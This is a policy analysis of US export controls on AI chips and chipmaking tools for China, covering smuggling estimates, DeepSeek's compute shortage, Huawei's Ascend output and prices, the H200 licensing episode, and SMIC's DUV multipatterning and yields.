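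CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match the Americans. It thought China could already equal the largest American training cluster of the time, which had about 100,000 chips. The largest American clusters have since grown much larger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia held 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026. That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

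Most of China's stock is probably foreign. Epoch AI puts the number of smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents. The H20s add 220,000, and the A800s and H800s add between 250,000 and 790,000, depending on how many were the weaker A800. The sum is 1.1 to 1.7 million, or between just over half and about five-sixths of a 2-million total. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* puts Chinese self-sufficiency in AI chips at 41 percent by 2025, up from under 10 percent in 2020, though that probably describes a year's purchases, not the accumulated stock. Some "Chinese" chips were also made abroad. According to AI Frontiers, Huawei illegally obtained over 2 million chips from TSMC up to 2024, more than it could get from factories in China.

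### How much leakage weakens the control

Smuggling grew as the rules tightened. Epoch AI's median estimate is that about 160,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. Its researchers combined two separate estimates, one based on chips missing from legitimate supply and the other on sales inside China. Court cases and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The rest depends mostly on a guess about what share of the missing chips investigators and journalists have found. The researchers assume about a quarter, but allow for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

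An earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2025), estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its central estimate is similar to Epoch AI's, but its range is even wider. Grunewald co-wrote the CNAS study, and Epoch AI borrowed part of his method, so the two studies are not fully independent.

Although a third of China's chip stock was smuggled, the control still kept many chips out of the country, because buyers in an open market would surely have bought more than smugglers could supply.

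Rented capacity could matter as much. The top figure in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, about 9 million H100-equivalents, is all the capacity that companies worldwide offer for rent. Chinese customers must be using less than that, because other customers use some of it. The low figure, 670,000, is about as large as the smuggled stock. Even that amount would have given Chinese developers about a third more computing power in 2025 than the chips in China could provide.

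### Serving users and training models

A chip shortage should show first in how many people a company can serve, and there is some evidence that it did. After releasing R1 in early 2025, DeepSeek restricted API access to its models, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand, according to AI Frontiers. Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, released GLM 4.7 in December 2025 and then had to cap daily sign-ups for its coding product at 20 percent of their earlier level, according to an Asia Society article that argues for tighter controls. The article also says that DeepSeek's service degrades regularly.

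This kind of rationing is suggestive evidence at best. A popular product can overwhelm any company's servers, and Gupta and colleagues noted in 2024 that American companies were also struggling to get H100s. AI Frontiers also cites press reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may be unused, partly because state-owned companies bought them for political reasons and run them badly. A country can have both idle chips and a shortage if the idle chips are in data centres too unreliable to serve a large model, but in that case better management would relieve some of the shortage without any imports.

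By the middle of 2026, Chinese-made chips may also have made it easier to serve users. Around that time, a transcript of a meeting between DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and investors leaked online. It mentions an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, calculated that those chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day if they mostly ran DeepSeek's smaller model. He estimated demand at 3 to 10 trillion, excluding the free chat service.

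Training is harder to move to Chinese hardware. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 chip does the work of three to five Huawei chips when serving users, but eight to ten when training a large model. Training also requires thousands of chips to exchange updates constantly, so one slow or broken machine delays the rest. DeepSeek and its competitor Moonshot still seem to reserve their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. A shortage of foreign chips may therefore hurt deployment first, but its effect on training may last longer.

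Liang has complained about the shortage for years. In 2024, AI Frontiers reports, he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He told the investors that China's biggest gap with the United States "lies in resources", according to the minutes cited in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai. Swissinfo's *Fundador de DeepSeek señala al acceso a computación como la mayor brecha* adds that he attributed differences in talent, models and applications to computing power, and that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, about 85 times as many.

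Liang also said that the shortage limits training. According to TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026), he told investors that DeepSeek's computing power could support only models of around ten billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. He presumably meant the parameters used to process any one piece of text, since DeepSeek's models have far more in total.

All these reports come from one meeting, and a Bloomberg story in Fortune (2026) noted that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript. Liang was also raising money, and a founder who wants money for chips has a reason to call them the bottleneck. But he had said much the same in 2024, when DeepSeek still refused outside investment.

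Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones have grown. In July 2025 AI Frontiers judged from benchmark scores that the two countries' models were fairly evenly matched, though it thought the gap in chips could widen over the next year or two and let American companies train much better systems. A year later, according to Swissinfo, DeepSeek put itself 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and hoped to cut that to three to six months. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gives a range of six to 18 months for China's AI industry as a whole. The change from rough parity to a lag of about a year is consistent with a delayed effect, but it compares test scores with one executive's opinion. Benchmarks can also hide a gap if both countries' models score near the top.

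### Do capable Chinese models show that the controls failed?

Many people doubt that export controls on chips slow Chinese AI. Within days of the release of DeepSeek's R1, Brookings (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI by pushing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Gupta and colleagues had already concluded that better software can defeat any limit based on hardware. They cited Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model, which was trained on H20s, chips that the United States then allowed Tencent to buy. It scored as well as or better than leading open models of 2024, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. In April 2026 Chatham House still expected export controls alone to largely fail to slow Chinese AI.

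The reply to these critics is that the controls could have worked even if Chinese models are good, so long as the same laboratories would have built better ones with more chips. RAND's researchers add that DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that the early rules had failed to stop, so its success is weak evidence about what an effective ban would do. They also doubt that scarcity makes engineers more inventive. If having few chips were an advantage, poor start-ups would lead the field. Over 12 years, better methods have halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, and American companies pursue the same savings.

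More chips also allow more experiments. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newer chips would take about 49 days to complete the main training run of a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of China's strongest, while 50,000 GB300s could in theory finish in five days. That run may account for a fifth or less of the computing used to develop the model. The rest includes tests of designs and data, many of which fail. A laboratory with slow chips can still complete the main run if it waits longer, but it will have tried fewer ideas beforehand.

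RAND's figure for efficiency makes it possible to check roughly whether DeepSeek's reported lag is the size that a shortage of computing power would produce. If the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, the same chips achieve 2.8 times as much after a year. OpenAI also quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Together these raise a leading company's effective computing power by 4 × 2.8, or about 11 times a year. Swissinfo reports that DeepSeek works with about a twentieth of its American rivals' computing power. If DeepSeek has equally good methods, its lag is the time a leader needs to grow twentyfold:

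lag = ln 20 ÷ ln 11.3 ≈ 1.24 years, or about 15 months

This falls in the middle of DeepSeek's own range of 12 to 18 months. If the leader's computing power grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with global chip sales, the lag is 18 months. If DeepSeek really has 85 times less computing power than OpenAI, the faster growth rate gives 22 months. The calculation oversimplifies by treating effective computing power as the only thing that determines how good a model is, but it shows that a laboratory can be badly short of chips and still release impressive models a year or so after its rivals.

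The same arithmetic implies that the controls have a limited effect. Doubling DeepSeek's computing power would shorten its lag by only three or four months, and quadrupling it by seven or eight. On these assumptions, the smuggled chips that make up a third of China's stock shorten its lag by about two months. Unless a chip ban cuts a rival's computing power many times over, it delays the rival by months, and the value of that delay depends on what happens during it.

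The evidence doesn't show how much of the shortage the American controls caused. DeepSeek refused outside investment for years, so some of its shortage may have come from having less money than OpenAI, despite what Liang said in 2024. Since the second half of 2025, the Chinese government has itself kept out Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to license, including the H200. The shortages of 2026 are therefore good evidence of what happens to developers who lack chips, but weaker evidence about American policy. Chinese developers may also have learned from the outputs of American models without permission, as Anthropic and the US Treasury secretary have alleged. If they did, their lag understates how far behind they would be without copying.

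The critics are right that the controls did not keep China from building capable models, and nothing in the record suggests that a tighter ban would have. Their stronger claim, that the controls made no difference or even helped, doesn't follow from R1 or Hunyuan-Large, because their developers trained both models on Nvidia chips they had bought legally. The loss of the H20 is a better test, and its effects on newly trained models should appear by October 2027. If Chinese developers have not fallen further behind by then, either Chinese chips will have made up for the loss or computing power will have mattered less than both sides assume.

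## Does denying finished chips speed up domestic substitution?

Huawei is the Chinese company most likely to make up for the loss of Nvidia's chips. It expects to earn about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Critics of the US export controls think the controls gave Huawei much of this business.

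They argue that buyers who are denied Nvidia chips turn to Chinese chipmakers, which use the revenue to make better chips and expand production. They add that the buyers' engineers rewrite their software for the Chinese chips, so the buyers have less reason to return to Nvidia if the ban ends.

Nvidia makes this case most loudly. Eastland (2025) quoted a company statement that "three years of overbroad export controls fueled America's foreign competitors" (*China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance*). Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but some American officials reasoned the same way in deciding to license the H200, a more powerful relative of the H20. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that by selling China older chips "you can take market share away from Huawei". Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary for export controls, said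 that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*).

Some think tanks agree that denying China finished chips speeds up domestic substitution. CSIS argues that Chinese products only need to be nearly as good as foreign ones to win customers, whose money then pays for the next round of investment. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (2026) warns that strict controls shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market and let Chinese chips replace theirs.

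In his testimony to a Senate committee, *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) rejects the argument that denying China finished chips speeds up domestic substitution. He thinks China would pursue self-sufficiency anyway, and that loosening the controls "would subsidize it".

### China's plans before the controls

China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. Its government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and included semiconductors in its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. Feith also points out that China became dominant or self-sufficient in high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries and drones, although the United States never imposed comparable export controls on those industries.

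These examples show that China doesn't need a ban to pursue self-sufficiency, but a ban could speed it up. Before the controls, the government wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, but they mostly bought from Nvidia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, has said Nvidia had close to a monopoly on AI chips for Chinese data centres, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The controls gave Chinese companies their own reason to want a domestic supplier.

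The controls also changed what the Chinese state pays for. CSIS says Beijing used to spend most of its chip money on manufacturing because it assumed it could keep buying foreign technology, and that it has since committed huge sums to research. Huawei's phones show how far a company can switch to domestic suppliers when it has to. By 2024, five years after Washington blacklisted the company, its Pura 70 phones used 33 components from China and only five from abroad.

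The controls therefore seem to have increased demand for Chinese chips, which is the first step of the argument. The second step works only if Chinese chipmakers can meet that demand.

### Is Huawei short of customers or of capacity?

Huawei doesn't seem to have idle production lines that it could use to fill extra orders. In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, gave this reason for selling only small volumes abroad: "we do not have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China" (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). A month earlier, Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that one of Huawei's main AI chips was no longer available and that Chinese chips still could not fully replace the H200.

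Prices suggest the same. According to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, the Ascend 950PR sold for roughly 60,000 yuan a card at the start of 2026 and for more than 80,000 by September. The older 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000. Huawei also raised its quoted price for the 950DT, its most advanced AI chip, by 20 to 50 percent in two months, before the chip went on sale. Expensive memory explains part of these increases, but a company short of customers would have struggled to pass on that cost. Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller chipmaker, even gave ByteDance processors it had set aside for its own use.

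In these conditions, a customer that can no longer buy Nvidia chips has to wait for domestic ones. If it gets a Huawei chip, another Chinese customer goes without, and the country has no more computing power than before.

Extra demand could still increase output later by raising chipmakers' profits. But if Huawei's prices were a quarter higher as a result, the increase would account for only about $2.4 billion of its expected $12 billion in sales, and memory suppliers would take some of that. In December 2025, according to Eastland, Beijing was considering incentives worth up to $70 billion for domestic chipmaking. The state would probably spend that money over several years, but it would still be large compared with what Huawei would gain from tighter supply.

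A long backlog of orders also encourages chipmakers to build factories. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to increase its most advanced production fivefold in two years, and that Huawei is adding two factories. Both companies need foreign tools for much of this expansion. The backlog will help pay for more chips only if they can get those tools, so chip denial should speed up substitution less when the United States and its allies also deny equipment.

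### Moving software off Nvidia's platform

Factory capacity does not hold back the third step in the same way. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and code tuned for CUDA runs badly or not at all on other chips. Huawei has a rival platform called CANN. Once a developer has adapted a model to CANN, it can run the model on as many Huawei chips as it can get.

DeepSeek has publicly gone furthest in supporting Chinese chips. It optimized its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips and gave early access to Huawei but not to the American chipmakers Nvidia or AMD. Tom's Hardware credits V4 with much of the rush to buy Huawei's 950PR. Another developer, Zhipu, built its GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese chips, according to Brookings.

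Most of this progress is in running models, since the leading Chinese laboratories still train mainly on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Xu expects many Chinese developers to start training on 950DT systems in 2027, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*.

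This may be the most lasting effect of chip denial. Building more factories can end a shortage of factory space, but engineers who have spent two years learning CANN will still know it if the US changes its policy. The effect is hard to measure, since V4 still runs on Nvidia chips and a developer can support both platforms.

### How good Huawei's chips are

The table compares Huawei's current and planned chips with three of Nvidia's, using figures collected by Tom's Hardware. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.

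| Chip | Release | 8-bit speed (petaflops) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Late 2023 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | Late 2025 | 5 | 8 |
| Nvidia R200 | Late 2026 | 17.5 | 19.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 (planned) | 2 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 (planned) | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 (planned) | 7.2 | 38.4 |

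The table halves the speeds that Tom's Hardware lists for the H200 (4 petaflops) and the B300 (10 petaflops). Those figures seem to assume the chip can skip zeros in the data, a shortcut that doubles its rated speed but that developers can rarely use in full. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with better memory, and the H100's rating under American export rules works out to about 2 petaflops.

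On these numbers, Huawei will match the arithmetic speed of the H100, a chip from 2022, in early 2027. Feith cites an estimate that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. In the table, the ratio to Huawei's 950DT is five for Nvidia's B300 and 17.5 for its R200. The R200's ratio falls to about nine when Huawei's 960DT arrives.

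Huawei is much closer to Nvidia in memory speed, which matters most when a model is answering users. The 950DT moves data almost as fast as the H200. This helps explain why Chinese companies have switched to domestic chips sooner for running models than for training them. But Huawei has only promised the chips that follow the 950DT, and it has not explained where or how it will make the memory.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. It says its systems will soon link as many as 100,000 in one cluster. This takes extra electricity, which buyers have more reason to accept if they cannot get Nvidia chips.

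### Why estimates of Chinese output differ

Analysts who disagree about how many AI chips China makes are often counting different things. Some count dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. Others count finished chips, which may contain more than one die, and still others add up total computing power.

The 2 million "chips" that Huawei tricked TSMC into making were dies. According to CSIS, Huawei puts two dies in each Ascend 910C, so these were enough for 1 million finished chips, minus any lost in packaging. An analyst who counts finished 910Cs as Chinese production without checking where the dies were made will overstate what Chinese factories can do.

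Estimates differ just as much depending on whether they count chips or computing power. Huawei reportedly aims to produce about 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026. Each has half the arithmetic speed of an H100, so together they would equal about 375,000 H100s. The Institute for Progress, whose estimate Feith quotes, expects Huawei's 2026 output to equal between 62,000 and 160,000 B300s. A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so that range equals 155,000 to 400,000 H100s. Huawei's target is therefore near the top of the institute's range, although the figures of 750,000 and 62,000 seem to conflict.

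| Quantity | As reported | In H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 950PR target for 2026 | 750,000 finished chips | About 375,000 |
| Institute for Progress estimate of Huawei's 2026 output | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | 155,000 to 400,000 |
| DeepSeek's planned data centre | At least 160,000 950DT chips | At least 80,000 |
| Nvidia H200s held in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 finished chips | About 600,000 |

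The target of 750,000 chips fits Huawei's revenue forecast. At 60,000 to 80,000 yuan each, the chips would bring in roughly $7–9 billion, leaving $3–5 billion to come from the 910C and other products. But the target and forecast could both be too optimistic. Tom's Hardware describes SMIC's yields as a continuing problem, and no independent count of Huawei's 2026 production has established whether they are.

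Claims about market share are even less reliable. Huang has put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero. Xu thinks Huawei's share is larger than Nvidia's, but he offered no data and admitted that good figures are hard to find. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. If Huawei meets its forecast, it will average $3 billion a quarter in 2026, so Nvidia's legal sales that quarter were close to Huawei's, and its share was well above zero.

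Market shares also leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025, which exceeds Huawei's 950PR target for 2026. Huawei may well sell the most AI chips in China while Nvidia supplies more of the new computing power.

### The H200 as a test case

The substitution argument became policy in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials had concluded that these sales could slow China's push for chip independence without giving up the American lead, as long as newer chips stayed off limits.

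The Bureau of Industry and Security published the terms in January 2026. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed 50 percent of what Nvidia shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Exporters also had to show that the sales would not reduce supply to American buyers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Because the chips passed through the country on their way from Taiwan to China, the government could collect a 25 percent tariff on them. The government later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

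Beijing had already begun rejecting Nvidia chips that Washington allowed it to buy. In August 2025, citing security concerns, it told companies to stop buying the H20, after Nvidia had promised customers about 700,000 of them, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. A month later, it ordered ByteDance and Alibaba to cancel purchases of the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia designed for China, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*.

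China treated the H200 in much the same way. Within days of Trump's announcement, Sacks said, "They're rejecting our chips." China had received no H200s by April 2026, according to Feith, and in July Kessler told Congress that exports were "minimal". That month, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese processors for running them.

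By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large Chinese companies had each received around 10,000. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because dividing the $2.4 billion by 600,000 chips gives only $4,000 each, far less than any H200 sells for. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales that quarter, or the sources overestimated the stockpile.

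On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* notes that these sales made up about 2 percent of the company's revenue and that Huang, who had lobbied for them, had resigned the week before. Trump has since said that Nvidia "didn't even sell that many" H200s and that he might allow its newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. Congress may decide first, since its negotiators are considering whether to include the AI Overwatch Act in the annual defence bill. The act would write limits on exports of the most capable chips into law.

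Too few H200s reached China to show how Huawei would have fared against them, but they probably wouldn't have taken much of its business. Bloomberg's analysts thought the H200 could bring Nvidia $10 billion a year in China. Together with Huawei's $12 billion, that is less than half of the $50 billion at which Huang valued the whole Chinese market in 2025. Other Chinese chipmakers would supply some of the rest, but Huawei would still have had plenty of buyers.

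Chinese companies wanted more Nvidia chips than they were getting. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 workstation cards, a weaker product that American rules still allow. The orders were worth more than $35 billion, nearly three times Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for the year. Nvidia has told partners that they may receive only 5 to 10 percent of what they asked for. Buyers who expect rationing tend to order more than they need, so true demand is surely lower than the orders suggest. It is still large enough to show that Huawei has not replaced Nvidia for the companies that buy the most chips.

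### Why Beijing kept out chips its companies wanted

Sacks's explanation is that Beijing wants to protect Huawei. If he is right, Chinese officials believe that Nvidia's sales would reduce Huawei's, which is part of the substitution argument. An American ban then helps Beijing by keeping out Huawei's competition without Chinese officials having to refuse chips to their own companies.

But this also weakens the case for selling. Beijing can protect demand for Chinese chips by limiting imports, and it has. The argument for licensing the H200 assumed that China would buy whatever Washington allowed and lose interest in its own chips. Beijing's reported instructions in July reserved the H200 for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and left running models to domestic suppliers. On those terms, the United States would supply the computing power China most lacks, while Huawei kept its customers.

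Beijing may also have had other reasons. Feith suggests that some officials may be holding out for Blackwell chips, or that Chinese companies were already getting better chips through smuggling and overseas data centres. UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*, which relays a TechCrunch report, reports that leading Chinese laboratories had found access to Blackwell chips abroad. The American rule of November 2026 is meant to restrict such access. If Beijing approves large H200 imports after the laboratories lose that access, its earlier refusals will seem to have come more from a preference for better chips than from a commitment to Huawei.

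A supporter of the substitution argument could reply that the controls taught Beijing to refuse American chips. Xu has said that China cannot accept a future in which others decide whether to sell it chips. China might have behaved differently had the United States never imposed the controls. Nobody can test that now, and a government deciding today has to deal with a China that is already wary of relying on American chips. The H200 episode suggests that selling somewhat older chips will not persuade China to depend on Nvidia again.

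### How large the effect is likely to be

No one has measured how much of China's chip production exists because of the ban, but the figures for 2026 limit how large the short-run effect could be. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong, if there really are 600,000, have more computing power than all the 950PR chips Huawei hopes to make that year. Even if the controls caused all of Huawei's 950PR production, those chips would not make up for the H200s that China went without.

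Over a longer period, what matters is whether the ban makes Chinese output grow faster. Suppose that Huawei starts from 375,000 H100-equivalents a year and that a ban costs China 600,000 a year in imports. Suppose also that output would grow by 50 percent a year without the ban and 60 percent with it, the same rates as in the earlier stock-and-flow model. The extra output in year *n*, in millions of H100-equivalents, is

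0.375 × (1.6ⁿ − 1.5ⁿ)

After five years, the extra output totals about 2.1 million chips, while the lost imports total 3 million. The extra output overtakes the lost imports in the sixth year, or in the eighth if the ban raises growth only from 50 to 55 percent. Doubling the starting output, to allow for Huawei's other chips and its Chinese competitors, moves the first date from the sixth year to the fifth. Both dates are later if China would have bought more than 600,000 chips a year without the ban.

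An increase of ten percentage points seems too high while SMIC's production lines are full and the state is ready to spend far more on chips than Huawei gains from the ban. A few points is more plausible. For roughly the next five years, denying China chips probably takes away considerably more computing power than it prompts China to produce. The estimate becomes much less certain after that, because small differences in growth compound and the outcome depends on how many tools Chinese factories can buy.

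Unsold stock at Huawei would be strong evidence that this estimate is too low. If large shipments of Nvidia chips reached China and Huawei responded by cutting prices or production, it must have been short of customers, and a ban would increase its output directly. Large exports by Huawei would also suggest that its factories had caught up with demand at home. Huawei is looking at markets including Malaysia and Egypt, but still says it has too few chips to meet Chinese demand.

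The evidence on software may come sooner. If Chinese laboratories train their best models of 2027 on Huawei's 950DT, as Xu expects many developers to start doing, Huawei will have overcome the software weakness that is the main reason those laboratories still pay triple for an H200 server.

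## Why equipment controls act slowly, and how much they constrain

Chinese factories that make advanced chips are already at full capacity, so the number of AI chips China can make later this decade depends largely on the tools those factories can buy. The refusal since 2019 to sell China EUV lithography machines provides the longest record of how an equipment control works in practice.

### Seven years without EUV

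In 2019 ASML was ready to ship EUV machines to China, and SMIC planned to develop a manufacturing process for them with European research centres, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. The Dutch government stopped the sale at American request. SMIC lost very little at first, because it had just begun selling 14-nanometre chips, which don't require EUV, and TSMC had already shown that a factory could mass-produce 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines alone.

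SMIC took the same route. By July 2022, and perhaps a year earlier, it was selling 7-nanometre processors for cryptocurrency mining. These are easier to make than phone processors because they lack the same dense on-chip memory. TechInsights' *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, an early analysis of the technology, forecast that SMIC's output would be very limited. A year later SMIC was making phone processors for Huawei.

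Gaps in the American rules helped SMIC keep buying tools. When the Bureau of Industry and Security blacklisted the company in December 2020, it applied a presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" to make chips of 10 nanometres and below. Few tools fit that description, because a factory can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of its equipment when it moves from 14-nanometre chips to finer ones. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Bureau approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers. Fuller (2023), a scholar of China's chip industry, found that licensing stayed loose after the October 2022 rule. SMIC also ordered tools in the name of its older factories when only its advanced one could plausibly use them.

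The lack of EUV began to matter when SMIC tried to go beyond 7 nanometres. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee that China's best factories were two generations behind the industry leaders in 2019 and had since fallen three behind. McGuire helped design American export controls and wants them tightened, but other evidence supports his account. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that Huawei's AI chips would stay on 7-nanometre technology until at least 2026, eight years after TSMC introduced it. Grunewald, whose estimates of delay appear earlier, saw the first signs of the limit in 2023. The lack of EUV therefore took four to six years to have a visible effect, depending on how clear a sign one requires.

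Other equipment controls could work faster. Losing access to a machine affects a chipmaker only when it reaches the stage of development that requires that machine, and in 2019 SMIC was still years away from needing EUV. But SMIC uses DUV machines every day, so a ban on new ones would stop it from expanding as soon as it had installed the ones it had in storage.

### How a DUV machine prints a 7-nanometre chip

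The finest pattern a lithography machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light and on its numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light its optics can focus. In theory, the smallest distance from one line to the next, called the pitch, is

pitch = wavelength ÷ (2 × numerical aperture)

The best DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so their limit is about 71 nanometres. Standard EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light with an aperture of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 20 nanometres.

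SMIC's newest process, N+3, has metal lines 32.5 nanometres apart, according to a SemiAnalysis study of a Huawei phone processor reported in Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*. Halving the DUV limit gives 36 nanometres, which is still too wide. SMIC therefore uses self-aligned quadruple patterning on the tightest layers, which produces four lines for each line the machine prints.

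The factory first prints a line and coats its sides with a thin film. It then etches away the original line, leaving the film on each side as two narrower lines. Repeating the process on these two lines produces four. Further exposures then cut the lines to length. An EUV machine could in principle print the same lines in one exposure. SMIC needs at least two rounds of coating and etching as well as the cutting steps, and must keep them all aligned to within a few nanometres.

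N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6 process, which uses EUV for several layers. But the Huawei processor performs only about as well as the best phone chips of three years earlier and uses much more energy than current ones. In Epoch AI's comparison, the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest AI chips fits twice as many transistors as N+3 into the same area.

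Analysts disagree about how much further SMIC can advance. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. SemiAnalysis thinks SMIC's next process could approach the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre chips, and that the one after it might match Intel's current best. Epoch AI expects the next process to increase density by only about 20 percent and SMIC to remain in the 5-to-7-nanometre class until at least 2030. Dai's statement seems too strong, since both forecasts allow for some progress. But TSMC is also improving, and Epoch AI expects it to keep its twofold lead in density.

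### Yield and capacity in 2026

Multipatterning reduces yield, the share of chips that work. Hindustan Times reports that industry insiders put the yield of SMIC's N+3 process at about 40 percent, compared with a usual 80 percent. In 2023, CSIS's sources put SMIC's yield at roughly 50 percent. N+3 is harder than the process SMIC used in 2023, and the two figures may describe chips of different sizes, so the lower yield doesn't necessarily mean that SMIC has become worse at making chips.

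The lack of EUV is only part of the reason for these low yields. TSMC's early 7-nanometre production had a yield of 76 percent in 2017 without EUV. SMIC had less experience and had lost the help of American engineers. Fuller adds that factories need first-rate inspection machines to achieve high yields, and Chinese suppliers have made little progress with these.

Large chips suffer most, since each is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, yield falls exponentially with area:

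yield of large chip = (yield of small chip)^(large area ÷ small area)

Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70 percent for a phone processor of 137 square millimetres and calculates that the yield for a chip of 800 square millimetres would be only 12 percent. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged N+3 unsuitable for large data-centre chips for this reason. Huawei has partly avoided the problem by building each chip from smaller dies. The Ascend 910C contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the newer Ascend 950 contains two of about 400. On Epoch AI's assumption, the smaller die size raises the yield per die from 18 percent to 35 percent, close to the insiders' figure.

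Estimates of capacity vary more than estimates of yield. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) put China's output of relatively advanced chips at under 20,000 wafers, presumably a month, while 3DTested projects 60,000 a month in 2026 for SMIC alone. Reuters said China aimed for 100,000 within one to two years, and some of Nikkei's sources mentioned a target of another 500,000 by 2030, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, has reportedly begun 7-nanometre production in competition with SMIC, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

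| Quantity | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Yield from DUV multipatterning | About 40%, against a usual 80% | Insiders cited by Hindustan Times |
| Yield of a phone processor | 70%, an assumption | Epoch AI |
| China's advanced output, early 2026 | Under 20,000 wafers a month | Nikkei, cited by Reuters |
| SMIC's advanced capacity, 2026 | 60,000 wafers a month | 3DTested |
| Hua Hong's 7-nanometre output, end of 2026 | Several thousand wafers a month | heise online |

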